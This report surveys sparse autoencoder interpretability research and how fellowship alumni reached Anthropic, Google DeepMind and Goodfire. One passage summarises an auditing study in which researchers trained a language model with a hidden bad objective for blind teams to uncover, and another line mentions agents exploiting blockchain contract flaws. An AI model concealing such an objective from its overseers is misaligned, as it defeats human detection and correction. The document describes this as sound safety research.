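An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but doesn't explain how the model computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a related network, called a transcoder, to imitate an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts its output, again with a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. The direct influence of an earlier feature on a later one is then a product:

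influence = (activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

If the second factor is 0.5 and the earlier feature fires at 4, it adds 2 to the later feature's input. The activation depends on the text, but the 0.5 is fixed once training ends, so a researcher can see how two features are connected without running the model on any text. This isn't possible with ordinary SAE features across an MLP layer, because the connection between them changes with the input.

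To check whether transcoders were as readable as SAEs, the team examined 50 random features from each without knowing which was which. They could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE, a difference too small to mean much. Their case studies are more persuasive. In one, they guessed from a feature's connections alone that it responded to semicolons between academic citations in parentheses. They then read the texts on which it fired and found that they were right.

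Anthropic later used transcoders in its circuit tracing, which follows a computation from feature to feature inside a model. The idea behind this fellowship result had come partly from Anthropic itself. Dunefsky and colleagues credit earlier proposals by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic and by another group, neither of which had explored the idea in detail. They also thank Joshua Batson, a core contributor to *Towards Monosemanticity*, for the discussion that inspired them to investigate it. They contributed a working method and the evidence for it, a real advance that Anthropic could learn about without hiring any of them.

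The fellowship link is likely but not stated. The acknowledgements name AI Safety Support, which funded MATS in 2023, and Matthew Wearden, who worked at MATS by 2025. Biologists can also use the method. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same kind of calculation to models of individual cells.

### Tools and tests

Fellows put much of their effort into finding better ways to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE with.

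*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested SAEs on models trained on chess and Othello games. The state of the board is known, so a researcher can check whether an SAE has found a fact such as "there is a knight on F3." The paper also introduced p-annealing, a training method that gradually changes the sparsity penalty. Karvonen and Can Rager were both in the summer 2024 MATS cohort, but the paper lists them as independent researchers, so it is unclear how much of the work belongs to the fellowship.

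A test on board games may not carry over to ordinary text. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), by Karvonen, Rager, Samuel Marks and Nanda, turns SHIFT, a method Marks and others had developed to remove bias from classifiers, into a test of SAEs. A researcher trains a classifier on texts in which profession and gender always go together, then switches off the SAE features that seem to represent gender. If the SAE has isolated gender cleanly, the classifier gets better at recognising professions. The team used a language model to filter out features unrelated to gender, but scores with and without the filter correlated at 0.81, so a quick version of the test can omit the filter.

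In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined eight tests into one package and ran them on more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs.

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature and then predict where it fires |
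| Sparse probing | Whether one feature, or a few, can detect a given concept |
| Feature absorption | How often first-letter features miss words they should detect |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can move Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology and spares other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off features removes a bias, as in SHIFT |
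| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the features for one category leaves other categories alone |

Reconstruction at a given sparsity, the usual measure, was a poor guide to performance on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK but did best on five of the eight tests at typical sparsity levels. They were also the only design that generally separated concepts better as the dictionary grew. The original ReLU design was worst at reconstruction, but with more than 200 active features it was the best at detecting a concept with a single feature. These rankings may not hold for every model, since the Matryoshka advantage in removing bias disappeared on Pythia-160M, which is much smaller than Gemma 2 2B.

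SAEBench was a MATS project led by Karvonen and Rager. Three people at Decode Research helped build the infrastructure, David Chanin from the LASR Labs team worked on the absorption test, and Marks, by then at Anthropic, helped design and supervise the project. Wes Gurnee, a fellow, and his colleagues had earlier used the sparse probing test on neurons. OpenAI researchers adapted it to evaluate SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues built on both versions for SAEBench. This is a documented case of a lab using a fellow's method, though the fellow had not developed it for SAEs.

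Shared tools made this work easier. Chanin and colleagues trained their toy SAE with SAE Lens, a tool by MATS alumnus Joseph Bloom. Dunefsky and colleagues asked Bloom for advice on extending it. Many of the papers also rely on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers can look up the texts that activate a feature. Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia in 2023 and later built SAEBench's results browser at Decode Research. The papers that cite Neuronpedia credit Lin but no fellowship.

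Alumni were still working on tests in 2026. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that tests on language models are too noisy to show whether a new design is an improvement. They instead generate artificial activations from a known set of features that overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. These activations are built to satisfy the assumptions behind SAEs, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence, since real models may break those assumptions. The benchmark did reproduce known faults, such as SAEs that reconstruct well but have poor features. Both researchers had criticised the method they were now trying to improve. Chanin came from LASR Labs, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso is the MATS mentor who had written that the SAE bubble had popped. By May 2026 researchers were studying the tests themselves, in *Are Sparse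 Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

### SAEs against simpler methods

An SAE can beat other SAEs on every test and still be worse than a method that doesn't use SAEs. SAEBench includes several tasks on which simpler methods outperform SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is devoted to comparing SAEs with other methods, using 113 classification tasks such as recognising whether a headline appeared on the front page.

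An ordinary probe learns to predict the answer from a model's activations. The SAE version uses only the 16 or 128 features that differ most between positive and negative examples. The team expected this to help when the data were poor, because a few meaningful features leave less room for learning accidental patterns. In different experiments, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the labels, or tested the probe on altered examples, such as translations.

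If enough SAE probes are tried, some will win by luck. The team therefore tested what adding SAE probes to five standard methods would gain. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. It also brought no meaningful gain when examples were few or answers were unbalanced. For flipped labels and altered examples, where validation data would mislead, the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

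One feature helps explain the trouble with altered examples. It detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5. On French text it scored 0.64, because it never fired on the French phrase.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes had a small advantage over standard probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak comparison could explain it. When all probes used only the last token of a text, SAE probes outperformed standard ones on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use the whole text, and fell to 8.7% once the standard probes also had a good way to use it. The team didn't have Anthropic's dataset, so they couldn't rule out that it was one of the few on which SAE probes do better.

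In the SAEs' one modest success, a single feature was better than the standard probe at classifying sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had mislabelled. The team also compared eight SAE designs that labs and fellows had released between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

This was a MATS project, but its two lead authors were at MIT and one had a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, so they might well have done similar research without MATS. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, first author of the gated and JumpReLU papers, advised them. Nanda was the senior author, and his team at Google DeepMind published its own negative results in 2025.

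### Who originated what

The table lists the main contributions in rough order of date. "Origin" includes work by alumni whose papers don't name a fellowship.

| Contribution | Origin | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on Pythia models, September 2023 | Five authors, one of them a MATS fellow | A standard reference for the method |
| SAEs on a one-layer model, October 2023 | Anthropic | A standard reference for the method; source of the term "feature splitting" |
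| Neuronpedia, 2023 | Johnny Lin | Feature descriptions in the absorption and probing papers |
| SAE Lens, 2024 | Joseph Bloom, MATS alumnus | Toy SAEs in the absorption paper; work on transcoders |
| Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, 2024 | Google DeepMind | JumpReLU in Gemma Scope, which fellows used for several papers |
| SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | Anthropic | Evidence for the paper on canonical units |
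| TopK SAEs, June 2024 | OpenAI | Basis of BatchTopK |
| Transcoders, June 2024 | Proposed at Anthropic and elsewhere; developed by two newcomers with Nanda | Anthropic's circuit tracing; models of single cells |
| BatchTopK, July 2024 | MATS | Matryoshka SAEs; drug-discovery model |
| Board-game benchmark, July 2024 | Universities and independent researchers, two of them MATS fellows | p-annealing among the designs in SAEBench |
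| Feature absorption, September 2024 | LASR Labs | Test in SAEBench; motivation for Matryoshka SAEs |
| SHIFT-based tests, November 2024 | Two MATS fellows with Marks and Nanda | Two of the eight tests in SAEBench |
| SAEBench, December 2024 | MATS, with Decode Research and others | Evaluation of Matryoshka SAEs; trained SAEs for the probing paper |
| Matryoshka SAEs, December 2024 | MATS alumni, Noa Nabeshima and Nanda | Later work on distillation and hierarchical features |
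| No canonical units, February 2025 | Eight authors, three of them MATS fellows | Motivation for Matryoshka SAEs |
| SAE probes against simpler methods, February 2025 | MATS and MIT | A reference point for later work on SAE robustness and benchmarks |
| SynthSAEBench, February 2026 | LASR Labs alumnus and MATS mentor | Meant for comparing new SAE designs |

Fellows' methods were mostly variations on what labs had published or suggested. Their tests and criticism relied less on the labs' ideas, although they often used the labs' open models and SAEs. This makes sense because finding a fault in a public SAE takes much less computing power than training one on a commercial model.

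The work of fellows and labs overlapped more than the table suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues date the first versions of BatchTopK and JumpReLU to the same day, 19 July 2024. Nanda is an author of seven of the table's eleven papers with a fellowship connection, and also of the gated and JumpReLU papers. Some of what fellows contributed therefore came from a lab researcher's supervision. Google DeepMind could also learn about many of these results from Nanda, whether or not it hired the fellows.

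### What the citation counts add

In mid-September 2026, the MATS page for the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues listed 1,062 citations. In late October, MATS reported more than 17,000 citations for all its research, from over 215 publications, so the paper accounted for about 6% of the total. A late-October count for the paper would raise its share by only about 0.2 percentage points, because it had gained about 30 citations a month on average.

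This paper has more than 13 times as many citations as the average MATS publication, which has about 79. But that comparison counts the whole paper toward MATS, and only one of its five authors was a fellow. If the citations were split equally among the five, the fellow's share would be about 212, or 1.2% of MATS's total. A fair comparison would split the other papers' citations the same way, which would also shrink the total. MATS's record doesn't depend on this one paper, since it reports an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of its publications have at least 59 citations each.

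A citation doesn't show that later authors relied on the work. Kantamneni and colleagues cite the 2023 paper while questioning whether the method is useful, and their citation counts as much as one from someone who built on it. Authors also tend to cite the paper together with Anthropic's, so citation counts can't separate the influence of the two. The counts themselves may be inaccurate, because a database could treat two versions of the paper as different papers. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), for example, cites the conference version, with Robert Huben as first author. Some authors also don't check their references closely. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) credits the gated SAE paper to a "Rohin Sharkey" instead of Rohin Shah.

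Citations also can't show what would have happened without the fellowship. Cunningham might have done the project through EleutherAI anyway, and Anthropic's paper would almost certainly have appeared that October.

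## Routes into the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Public records show very few people moving from fellowship research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to these two teams. "Scaling Monosemanticity", Anthropic's main SAE paper of 2024, has 26 authors, of whom only Hoagy Cunningham is confirmed to have studied SAEs in a fellowship. A December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's team has eight authors, of whom only Josh Engels is confirmed to have done so. At least two of the other DeepMind authors had also been fellows, but they were known for other topics. Engels and those two had all worked with Neel Nanda, who leads the team.

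### How to trace a hire

Neither lab publishes career histories for its staff. The usual way to reconstruct a route is to find someone on a fellowship's page and later on a lab's paper, and assume the lab hired them in between. Cunningham's September 2023 SAE paper listed EleutherAI as an affiliation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a set of short research notes, lists Cunningham among the staff reviewing other groups' work. Anthropic therefore probably hired Cunningham within about seven months of the SAE paper.

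A paper's author list can include people outside the team and leave out people who did relevant work. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) lists 26 authors but gives the size of Anthropic's interpretability team as 18, so at least eight authors were not on the team at that point. Several colleagues who helped with datasets and images appear only in the acknowledgements. People whose work stayed confidential, or who left before a paper came out, may not be named at all.

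The list also doesn't separate employees from contractors, or long stays from short ones. For example, Callum McDougall, the thirteenth author, was at the company for about six months, according to McDougall's own biography.

Affiliations have a similar problem, because they usually record where someone did the work, which may not be where they work now. The January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues has a footnote for work done "prior to joining Anthropic", but many papers have no such note. Lab papers also rarely mention fellowships. The counts of fellows below are therefore minimums.

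### Hoagy Cunningham at Anthropic

In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 members, and the company estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability anywhere. It had hired ten people for the team in 2023 and planned to keep expanding it. Scaling up SAEs had been a major priority for the team since *Towards Monosemanticity* came out in October 2023, and Cunningham already had experience with the method.

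*Scaling Monosemanticity* lists its contributors' work in unusual detail. In its 2023 paper, Anthropic had trained SAEs on the neurons of an MLP layer, while Cunningham and co-authors had worked mainly on the residual stream. Anthropic switched to the residual stream for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Cunningham, with some help from Adly Templeton, ran the early tests of whether this would work. Cunningham also analyzed how completely the features covered known concepts and helped build tools for viewing features.

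This is the best evidence that an alumnus brought knowledge of SAEs to a lab, but it is limited. The 2023 paper was public, so Anthropic could have tried the residual stream without hiring anyone who wrote it. Templeton and colleagues also had their own reasons for choosing the residual stream. It is smaller than the MLP layer, so SAEs take less compute to train on it. It also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, which helps when a feature is spread across several of them.

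One of the bigger improvements to training came from Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's 2023 paper. Earlier SAEs kept every feature's vector at a fixed length to stop the network from evading the sparsity penalty. Bricken proposed including the length in the penalty instead:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder vector, and λ is the weight of the penalty. A feature that fires at 5 along a vector of length 1 contributes as much to the reconstruction as one that fires at 0.5 along a vector of length 10. The older penalty would count the first as 5 and the second as 0.5. The new one counts both as 5, so longer vectors no longer lower the penalty and researchers can let the lengths vary.

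The 2023 fellowship paper needed only one graphics processor, but much of the remaining work at Anthropic was large-scale engineering. The company's largest SAE had about 34 million features. The team had to split it across several processors, shuffle enormous sets of activations and build a system to run interdependent jobs on a cluster. Cunningham helped with test failures and code clean-up, but other people designed most of these systems.

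A newcomer with an SAE paper would have had only some of the skills the project required. In May 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team was advertising for managers, research scientists and research engineers. Anthropic has also said that some team members had earlier careers in astronomy, physics, mathematics, biology and data visualisation.

### Counting fellows on two Anthropic papers

*Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors. MATS records confirm one of them, Cunningham, as both a former fellow and an SAE alumnus. That is about 4% of the authors, or about 6% measured against the team of 18.

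McDougall may have been a second fellow. The publication list of Arthur Conmy, of Google DeepMind, shows McDougall, Conmy and Cody Rushing as joint first authors on a paper about copy suppression, in which part of a model makes the model less likely to repeat an earlier word. Nanda was the last author. Conmy and Rushing were both MATS fellows, so McDougall plausibly was too. That would raise the number of fellows to two of 26 but leave the number of SAE alumni at one, because the paper is about attention heads. McDougall is better known in this field for founding ARENA, which trained many people who later became fellows.

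It is also easy to count too many fellows, because people who weren't fellows can co-write fellowship papers. Monte MacDiarmid, another of the 26, co-wrote one about a neural network that solves mazes, but MATS names only Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer as the fellows on it.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), a joint project of Anthropic's alignment and interpretability teams, provides a second count. The researchers trained a model to have a hidden bad objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. The byline of their March 2025 forum post has 19 names, some of them usernames. It lists forum accounts, so it could leave out authors who didn't have one.

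At least two of the 19 had been fellows: Cunningham, again, and Johannes Treutlein. Of the two, only Cunningham had worked on SAEs as a fellow. According to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, Treutlein was a fellow in summer 2022 under Evan Hubinger and co-wrote a paper on the risks of models that make predictions. He then began a PhD and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024. The 2025 project drew on two teams, so its higher share of fellows doesn't show that the interpretability team had hired more of them.

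The two papers include only one SAE alumnus, who appears on both. Some authors may have had fellowships that their public biographies leave out, but fellows would make up a substantial share of Anthropic's 2024 team only if several authors had.

Wes Gurnee also joined Anthropic's interpretability team, but by a slower route. MATS's *Wes Gurnee* places him in the winter 2022–23 cohort under Nanda, where he studied ways of extracting concepts from superposition. He then finished a PhD at MIT and worked with fellows from later cohorts before joining the team. His fellowship paper used sparse probes rather than SAEs, and the PhD in between makes it hard to tell how much the fellowship contributed to the hire.

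### Anthropic's own training route

When Anthropic announced its Fellows Program, it said that its earlier outside collaborations had shown it could speed up safety research by supporting technically skilled people, whatever their previous experience. It had completed about a dozen of these collaborations in the previous year.

Anthropic's fellows originally worked full-time with its researchers for six months, though the company did not officially employ them. The programme now lasts four months. Mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one and develop it with them. Applicants don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or previous papers. Anthropic originally aimed for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. It reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, although some recent fellows may not have had time to finish.

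Anthropic's published hiring rate of over 35% would mean at least 70 hires if it applied to all of the more than 200 people who have taken part in its fellowship. The real number could be lower, because the rate covers only past cohorts and the total may include current fellows. Anthropic doesn't break the rate down by subject, so it isn't clear how many of those hired joined the interpretability team or had worked on SAEs.

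Some fellows were still doing SAE research in 2026. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson describe a project from the programme in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). An ordinary SAE gives a separate set of active features for every token, so a long conversation can produce millions of activations to read. To address this, they averaged the activations over each whole message from the user or the model and trained an SAE on the averages.

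They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge chose the new features over the ordinary ones as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to identify which of ten turns a set of features came from, it was right 74% of the time with the new features and 95% with the ordinary ones. The new features, which are averaged, therefore describe the general character of a message better but lose some of the detail that identifies it. A project like this gives the company a useful tool and four months of evidence about the people who made it.

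The Anthropic Fellows programme and MATS partly overlap. According to MATS, a 2025 study of AI agents that exploit flaws in blockchain contracts was a joint project of the two programmes. Adding their hires together could overstate the total, because anyone who took part in both could be counted twice.

The hiring rate may also come to include people hired for work that has little to do with safety. USC Viterbi's careers notice *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists tracks in reinforcement learning and machine learning systems performance as well as AI safety for the January 2027 intake, and a future rate might cover all of them.

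### Eight authors at Google DeepMind

Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that the fellows he supervised might join. He previously worked at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. In his August 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, he gave Conmy as an example of how the programme helps people into interpretability careers. Conmy, a former fellow of his, was working for him as head of the applied interpretability team.

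In its December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains its move away from trying to reverse engineer models completely. The post's authors are a small sample of the team's members. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the eight authors as Nanda and the seven other people in this table.

| Author | Known fellowship | Main subject of the fellowship | SAE alumnus? |
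|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Mentor | – | No |
| Josh Engels | MATS | SAE probes against simpler methods | Yes |
| Arthur Conmy | MATS, 2023 | Circuits and attention heads | Probably not |
| Bilal Chughtai | MATS | How networks learn group operations | No |
| Callum McDougall | Possibly MATS | Attention heads | Probably not |
| Senthooran Rajamanoharan | None known | – | No known link |
| János Kramár | None known | – | No known link |
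| Lewis Smith | None known | – | No known link |

At least three of the seven people who worked with Nanda on the post had been fellows, or four if McDougall is counted. Only Engels clearly did SAE research as a fellow. MATS names Engels as a fellow on the paper that found SAE probes gave little or no advantage over simpler methods. But Engels didn't need MATS for an introduction to the field, since Nanda says Engels and Conmy each had several very good interpretability papers before working with him. He adds that they say he still helped a fair amount. Engels also contributed to a paper with Anish Mudide, who was its MATS fellow, and others. It presents an SAE design that saves computing by sending each activation vector to one of several smaller SAEs.

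Conmy's reputation came from circuit discovery, which identifies the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. He worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, from 2022 to 2023. In 2023 he was also at MATS, did independent research, and joined DeepMind. His best-known paper from this period automates the search for circuits. He also published a short post in 2023 on training SAEs for one-layer models. He would count as an SAE alumnus if he wrote it during the fellowship, but this is unclear because he lists only the year.

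Conmy did most of his SAE research after DeepMind hired him, rather than bringing the method there from a fellowship. He was joint first author of the gated SAE paper and co-wrote the papers on JumpReLU and Gemma Scope.

Chughtai's fellowship paper, written with Nanda and Lawrence Chan, was about small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, not about SAEs. Adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2, is an example of such a combination. According to MATS, the networks consistently learned the same kind of algorithm, but the exact circuits and the order in which they developed varied between networks. Chughtai was at Apollo Research in January 2025 and had joined DeepMind by the end of that year. *Bilal Chughtai*, a profile from the research organisation FAR.AI, also lists DeepMind as the current employer.

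Former fellows are unlikely to have brought SAEs to DeepMind, given the order of events. Conmy's publication list names only six authors for each of the gated SAE and Gemma Scope papers, and Conmy is the only known former fellow among those named. DeepMind's team had been working on SAEs for about a year when Engels's fellowship paper came out in February 2025, and by then it was changing direction. In *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team Is Hiring*, a job advertisement for applied work, the team described "simple techniques like probing" as preferable to fancier ones like SAEs. It asked for careful comparisons with baselines and expected new staff to spend half their time implementing existing methods. Engels's paper made that kind of comparison, but DeepMind hasn't said why it hired Engels.

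These careers suggest that the fellowships did more to supply staff than to spread a method. A fellow who criticised SAEs joined the team, as did fellows known for work on circuits and group operations. All of them had worked on interpretability with Nanda. But the sample includes only people who were hired. Finding out whether researching SAEs made a difference would require knowing how many SAE fellows and other fellows applied, and the outcomes for each group.

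Stefan Heimersheim joined Google DeepMind without a known fellowship. Heimersheim's FAR.AI profile lists a PhD in astronomy, interpretability research at Apollo Research, work at FAR.AI until February 2026 and a current position at Google DeepMind. Heimersheim had co-written Conmy's paper on automated circuit discovery, so researchers could also meet future colleagues through ordinary collaboration.

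| Sample | People | Confirmed former fellows | Confirmed SAE alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic, May 2024 | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic, March 2025 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The DeepMind sample is small and dates from 19 months after the first Anthropic paper, by which time far more people had been through fellowships. The December post is also a statement of strategy by a few people, while Anthropic's 2024 paper needed a large engineering effort. Still, a January 2026 DeepMind paper on building probes for Gemini, the company's main model, has seven authors, again including Engels, Conmy and Chughtai, so the December post is less likely to be an unusual case.

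### Moves between the labs

McDougall left Anthropic for DeepMind after about six months. McDougall's work on *Scaling Monosemanticity* had included early studies of neighbouring features and refining a family of features about geography. By 2025 McDougall had co-authored the DeepMind team's negative results on SAEs and was first author of the technical paper on Gemma Scope 2. The job at Anthropic was probably the most relevant training for this work at DeepMind.

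Conmy moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in 2026, and some of his online profiles are out of date. His personal page, which has a publication list updated on 2 June 2026, still lists him at DeepMind, working on post-training to align Gemini better. An older MATS mentor page lists him there as a senior research engineer. Another MATS mentor page, *Arthur Conmy*, now describes him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic and includes alignment training methods among his areas.

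Conmy moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, but it is unclear whether he joined the interpretability team there. While still at DeepMind, he described mechanistic interpretability as research he had done previously. A count of alumni doing interpretability at Anthropic might therefore not include him.

It is harder to tell whether fellows who worked on SAEs have gone to OpenAI. MATS lists OpenAI among the organisations that have hired its alumni, but gives no names, dates or research subjects. Aleksandar Makelov, who has written with Nanda about evaluating SAEs, may be an alumnus who took this route, but the list doesn't confirm it.

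### When mentors hire their own fellows

Mentors can give an employer information about fellows that isn't in their papers. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that mentors assessed 56 fellows and judged that 77% (about 43) could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but that only 41% (about 23) could get a job offer from a lab's safety team. So mentors thought that at least 20 fellows could write a strong paper but not get a lab job. These forecasts could have been wrong, but they suggest that mentors see differences between fellows that someone reading the papers would miss.

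A mentor who leads a team knows a fellow's work directly and doesn't have to rely on a reference letter. Nanda describes his role as lending fellows his research taste, which includes choosing problems, designing experiments and knowing when to give up on an idea. A fellow who joins his team has already practised working the way he prefers. The arrangement can also help people without impressive credentials, since he selects fellows largely on a research sprint. He says his judgements of applicants are very noisy, and a 12-week project gives him a chance to correct them.

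Outside applicants are at a disadvantage, however good their papers are, because nobody on the team has watched them work. MATS gives fellows in more than one stream some access to the team. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that the 2024 extension cohort of 36 fellows visited DeepMind's London offices. An office visit helps an applicant much less than months of weekly meetings with the team's leader.

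Fellows may also find it risky to disagree with someone who could later help to hire them. Engels criticised SAEs in a paper with Nanda as senior author, but Nanda's own enthusiasm for SAEs had already faded by the month it appeared. The paper is therefore not evidence that fellows in Nanda's stream could safely contradict their mentor.

A team trained by its own leader might also share the leader's mistakes. In a December 2025 post, the DeepMind team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 SAE research, mainly by judging SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity instead of on useful tasks. In a comment, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability blamed the field's deference to its leading figures, especially Chris Olah of Anthropic. Hiring one's own fellows could make such deference worse, but it doesn't explain this case well. Most of the researchers known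 to have written DeepMind's 2024 SAE papers had no known fellowship, and Anthropic pursued the same method with few confirmed fellows on its team.

Mentors and former fellows also work together at Anthropic, though the clearest examples are outside interpretability. While at MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Hubinger supervised Treutlein, and both later worked at Anthropic and co-wrote the 2025 auditing paper. Nina Panickssery, another of Hubinger's former fellows, joined the company after studying how to steer models. The Anthropic Fellows Program formalizes this arrangement, since its mentors are employees and the company can hire the people they supervise.

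A hire by the mentor's own team is weaker evidence of a fellow's wider reputation than a hire by someone else, because the fellowship and the job both depend on the mentor's opinion. DeepMind hasn't published who decided on these hires, and a team leader at a large company rarely decides alone. Even so, Gurnee's job at Anthropic and Chughtai's earlier one at Apollo Research are better evidence of how other employers valued Nanda's fellows. Conmy's move to Anthropic is less informative because he already had about three years of experience at DeepMind.

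Because of that move, applicants can now also enter through the research sprint run by Nanda, a DeepMind researcher, and spend the fellowship under a mentor at Anthropic. MATS says that Conmy will interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take on.

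## Routes into Goodfire

Goodfire is a San Francisco startup that studies how AI models work internally and sells tools based on that research. In February 2026 its head of product said that many of its full-time staff had gone through MATS. Public records confirm fellowship work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for only one staff member, Michael Pearce. Several of its other researchers came from Apollo Research, including one who had mentored Pearce, and others came from frontier labs, universities and ordinary technology companies.

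### The founders and their first products

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024, and none of them came through an SAE fellowship. Ho had founded RippleMatch, a recruiting startup, and Balsam had been its head of AI, according to South Park Commons' *Goodfire*. McGrath had co-founded the interpretability team at DeepMind. Contrary Research reports that he left Google in March 2024 for South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to work on next. He met the other two after writing a document that matched many of their views.

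Goodfire built its first products on SAEs for Llama, Meta's family of open models. It published its first work on steering Llama 3 in September 2024. Steering with an SAE means turning a feature up or down while the model writes. In December it launched Ember, which gave outside developers access to its tools. In January 2025 it released two SAEs for anyone to download, for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B.

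Products like these need people who can train an SAE and work out what its features mean. In a demonstration during Latent Space's podcast interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), Goodfire engineer Mark Bissell amplified feature 43205 in Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters. The model began to write in Gen Z slang but could still use its software tools. A person or another model first had to identify this feature as being about slang, and there were tens of thousands of others to label.

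In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath called the usual method of labelling features "a little primitive". Besides reading the texts that activate a feature, McGrath would steer the model with the feature and check which other features influence it. Balsam added that when Goodfire trains an SAE for a customer, the work begins once the SAE is trained. Fellows had practised much of this work on small models, so Goodfire, which sells it, had good reason to be interested in them.

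McGrath also said Goodfire could not productively spend a million dollars on a single training run, because the field lacked good enough methods. So another researcher with ideas may help the company more than additional computing power.

Goodfire doesn't seem to have depended on SAE alumni to get started, though. It credits six people on its posts about Ember and the open Llama SAEs, and none is a known SAE alumnus. SAE skills also became less rare. By February 2026, Bissell considered the techniques for ordinary SAEs "pretty well established", and Goodfire's platform could train them.

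### Michael Pearce's route

Pearce was in the summer 2024 MATS cohort (MATS 6.0) under Lee Sharkey. According to MATS's *Michael Pearce*, Pearce worked on meta-SAEs, which split an SAE's features into smaller parts, and on transformer designs that are easier to interpret. Pearce also chose an SAE's settings and design using minimum description length, which favours the SAE that allows the shortest complete description of the activations.

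In a simplified example, naming one feature in a dictionary of 1,024 takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and naming one in a dictionary of 65,536 takes 16. If the small SAE needs 20 active features for a typical token, listing them takes 200 bits. A large SAE that needs only 10 takes 160 bits, so its description is shorter. If it needs 15, the list takes 240 bits and the small SAE is better. A full calculation also counts the bits for each feature's strength and for the reconstruction error. Unlike sparsity alone, the method gives a researcher a reason to stop enlarging a dictionary.

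At Goodfire, Pearce applies interpretability to scientific models. Pearce was the first author of an August 2025 study of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and of an April 2026 study that explains predictions about 4.2 million genetic variants. By autumn 2025, little more than a year after the fellowship, Goodfire listed Pearce as one of the leaders of its research on scientific discovery.

Pearce's case fits the idea of a fellowship as a route into industry better than most, since Pearce worked on SAEs shortly before joining a company that trained them. But Pearce already had a PhD in theoretical physics from Stanford, on how populations evolve and how complex ecosystems behave. That background could have appealed to a company working on genomes even without the fellowship. Pearce may have learned interpretability skills in the fellowship and biology during the PhD, and it is hard to say which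 mattered more.

### Arrivals from Apollo Research and Decode Research

Sharkey, Pearce's mentor, also works at Goodfire. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, Sharkey was previously a research engineer at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and worked there on SAEs as a way to address superposition. Sharkey then co-founded Apollo Research and was its chief strategy officer. That work at Conjecture came before the first fellowship papers on SAEs, so Sharkey's expertise did not come from those fellowships.

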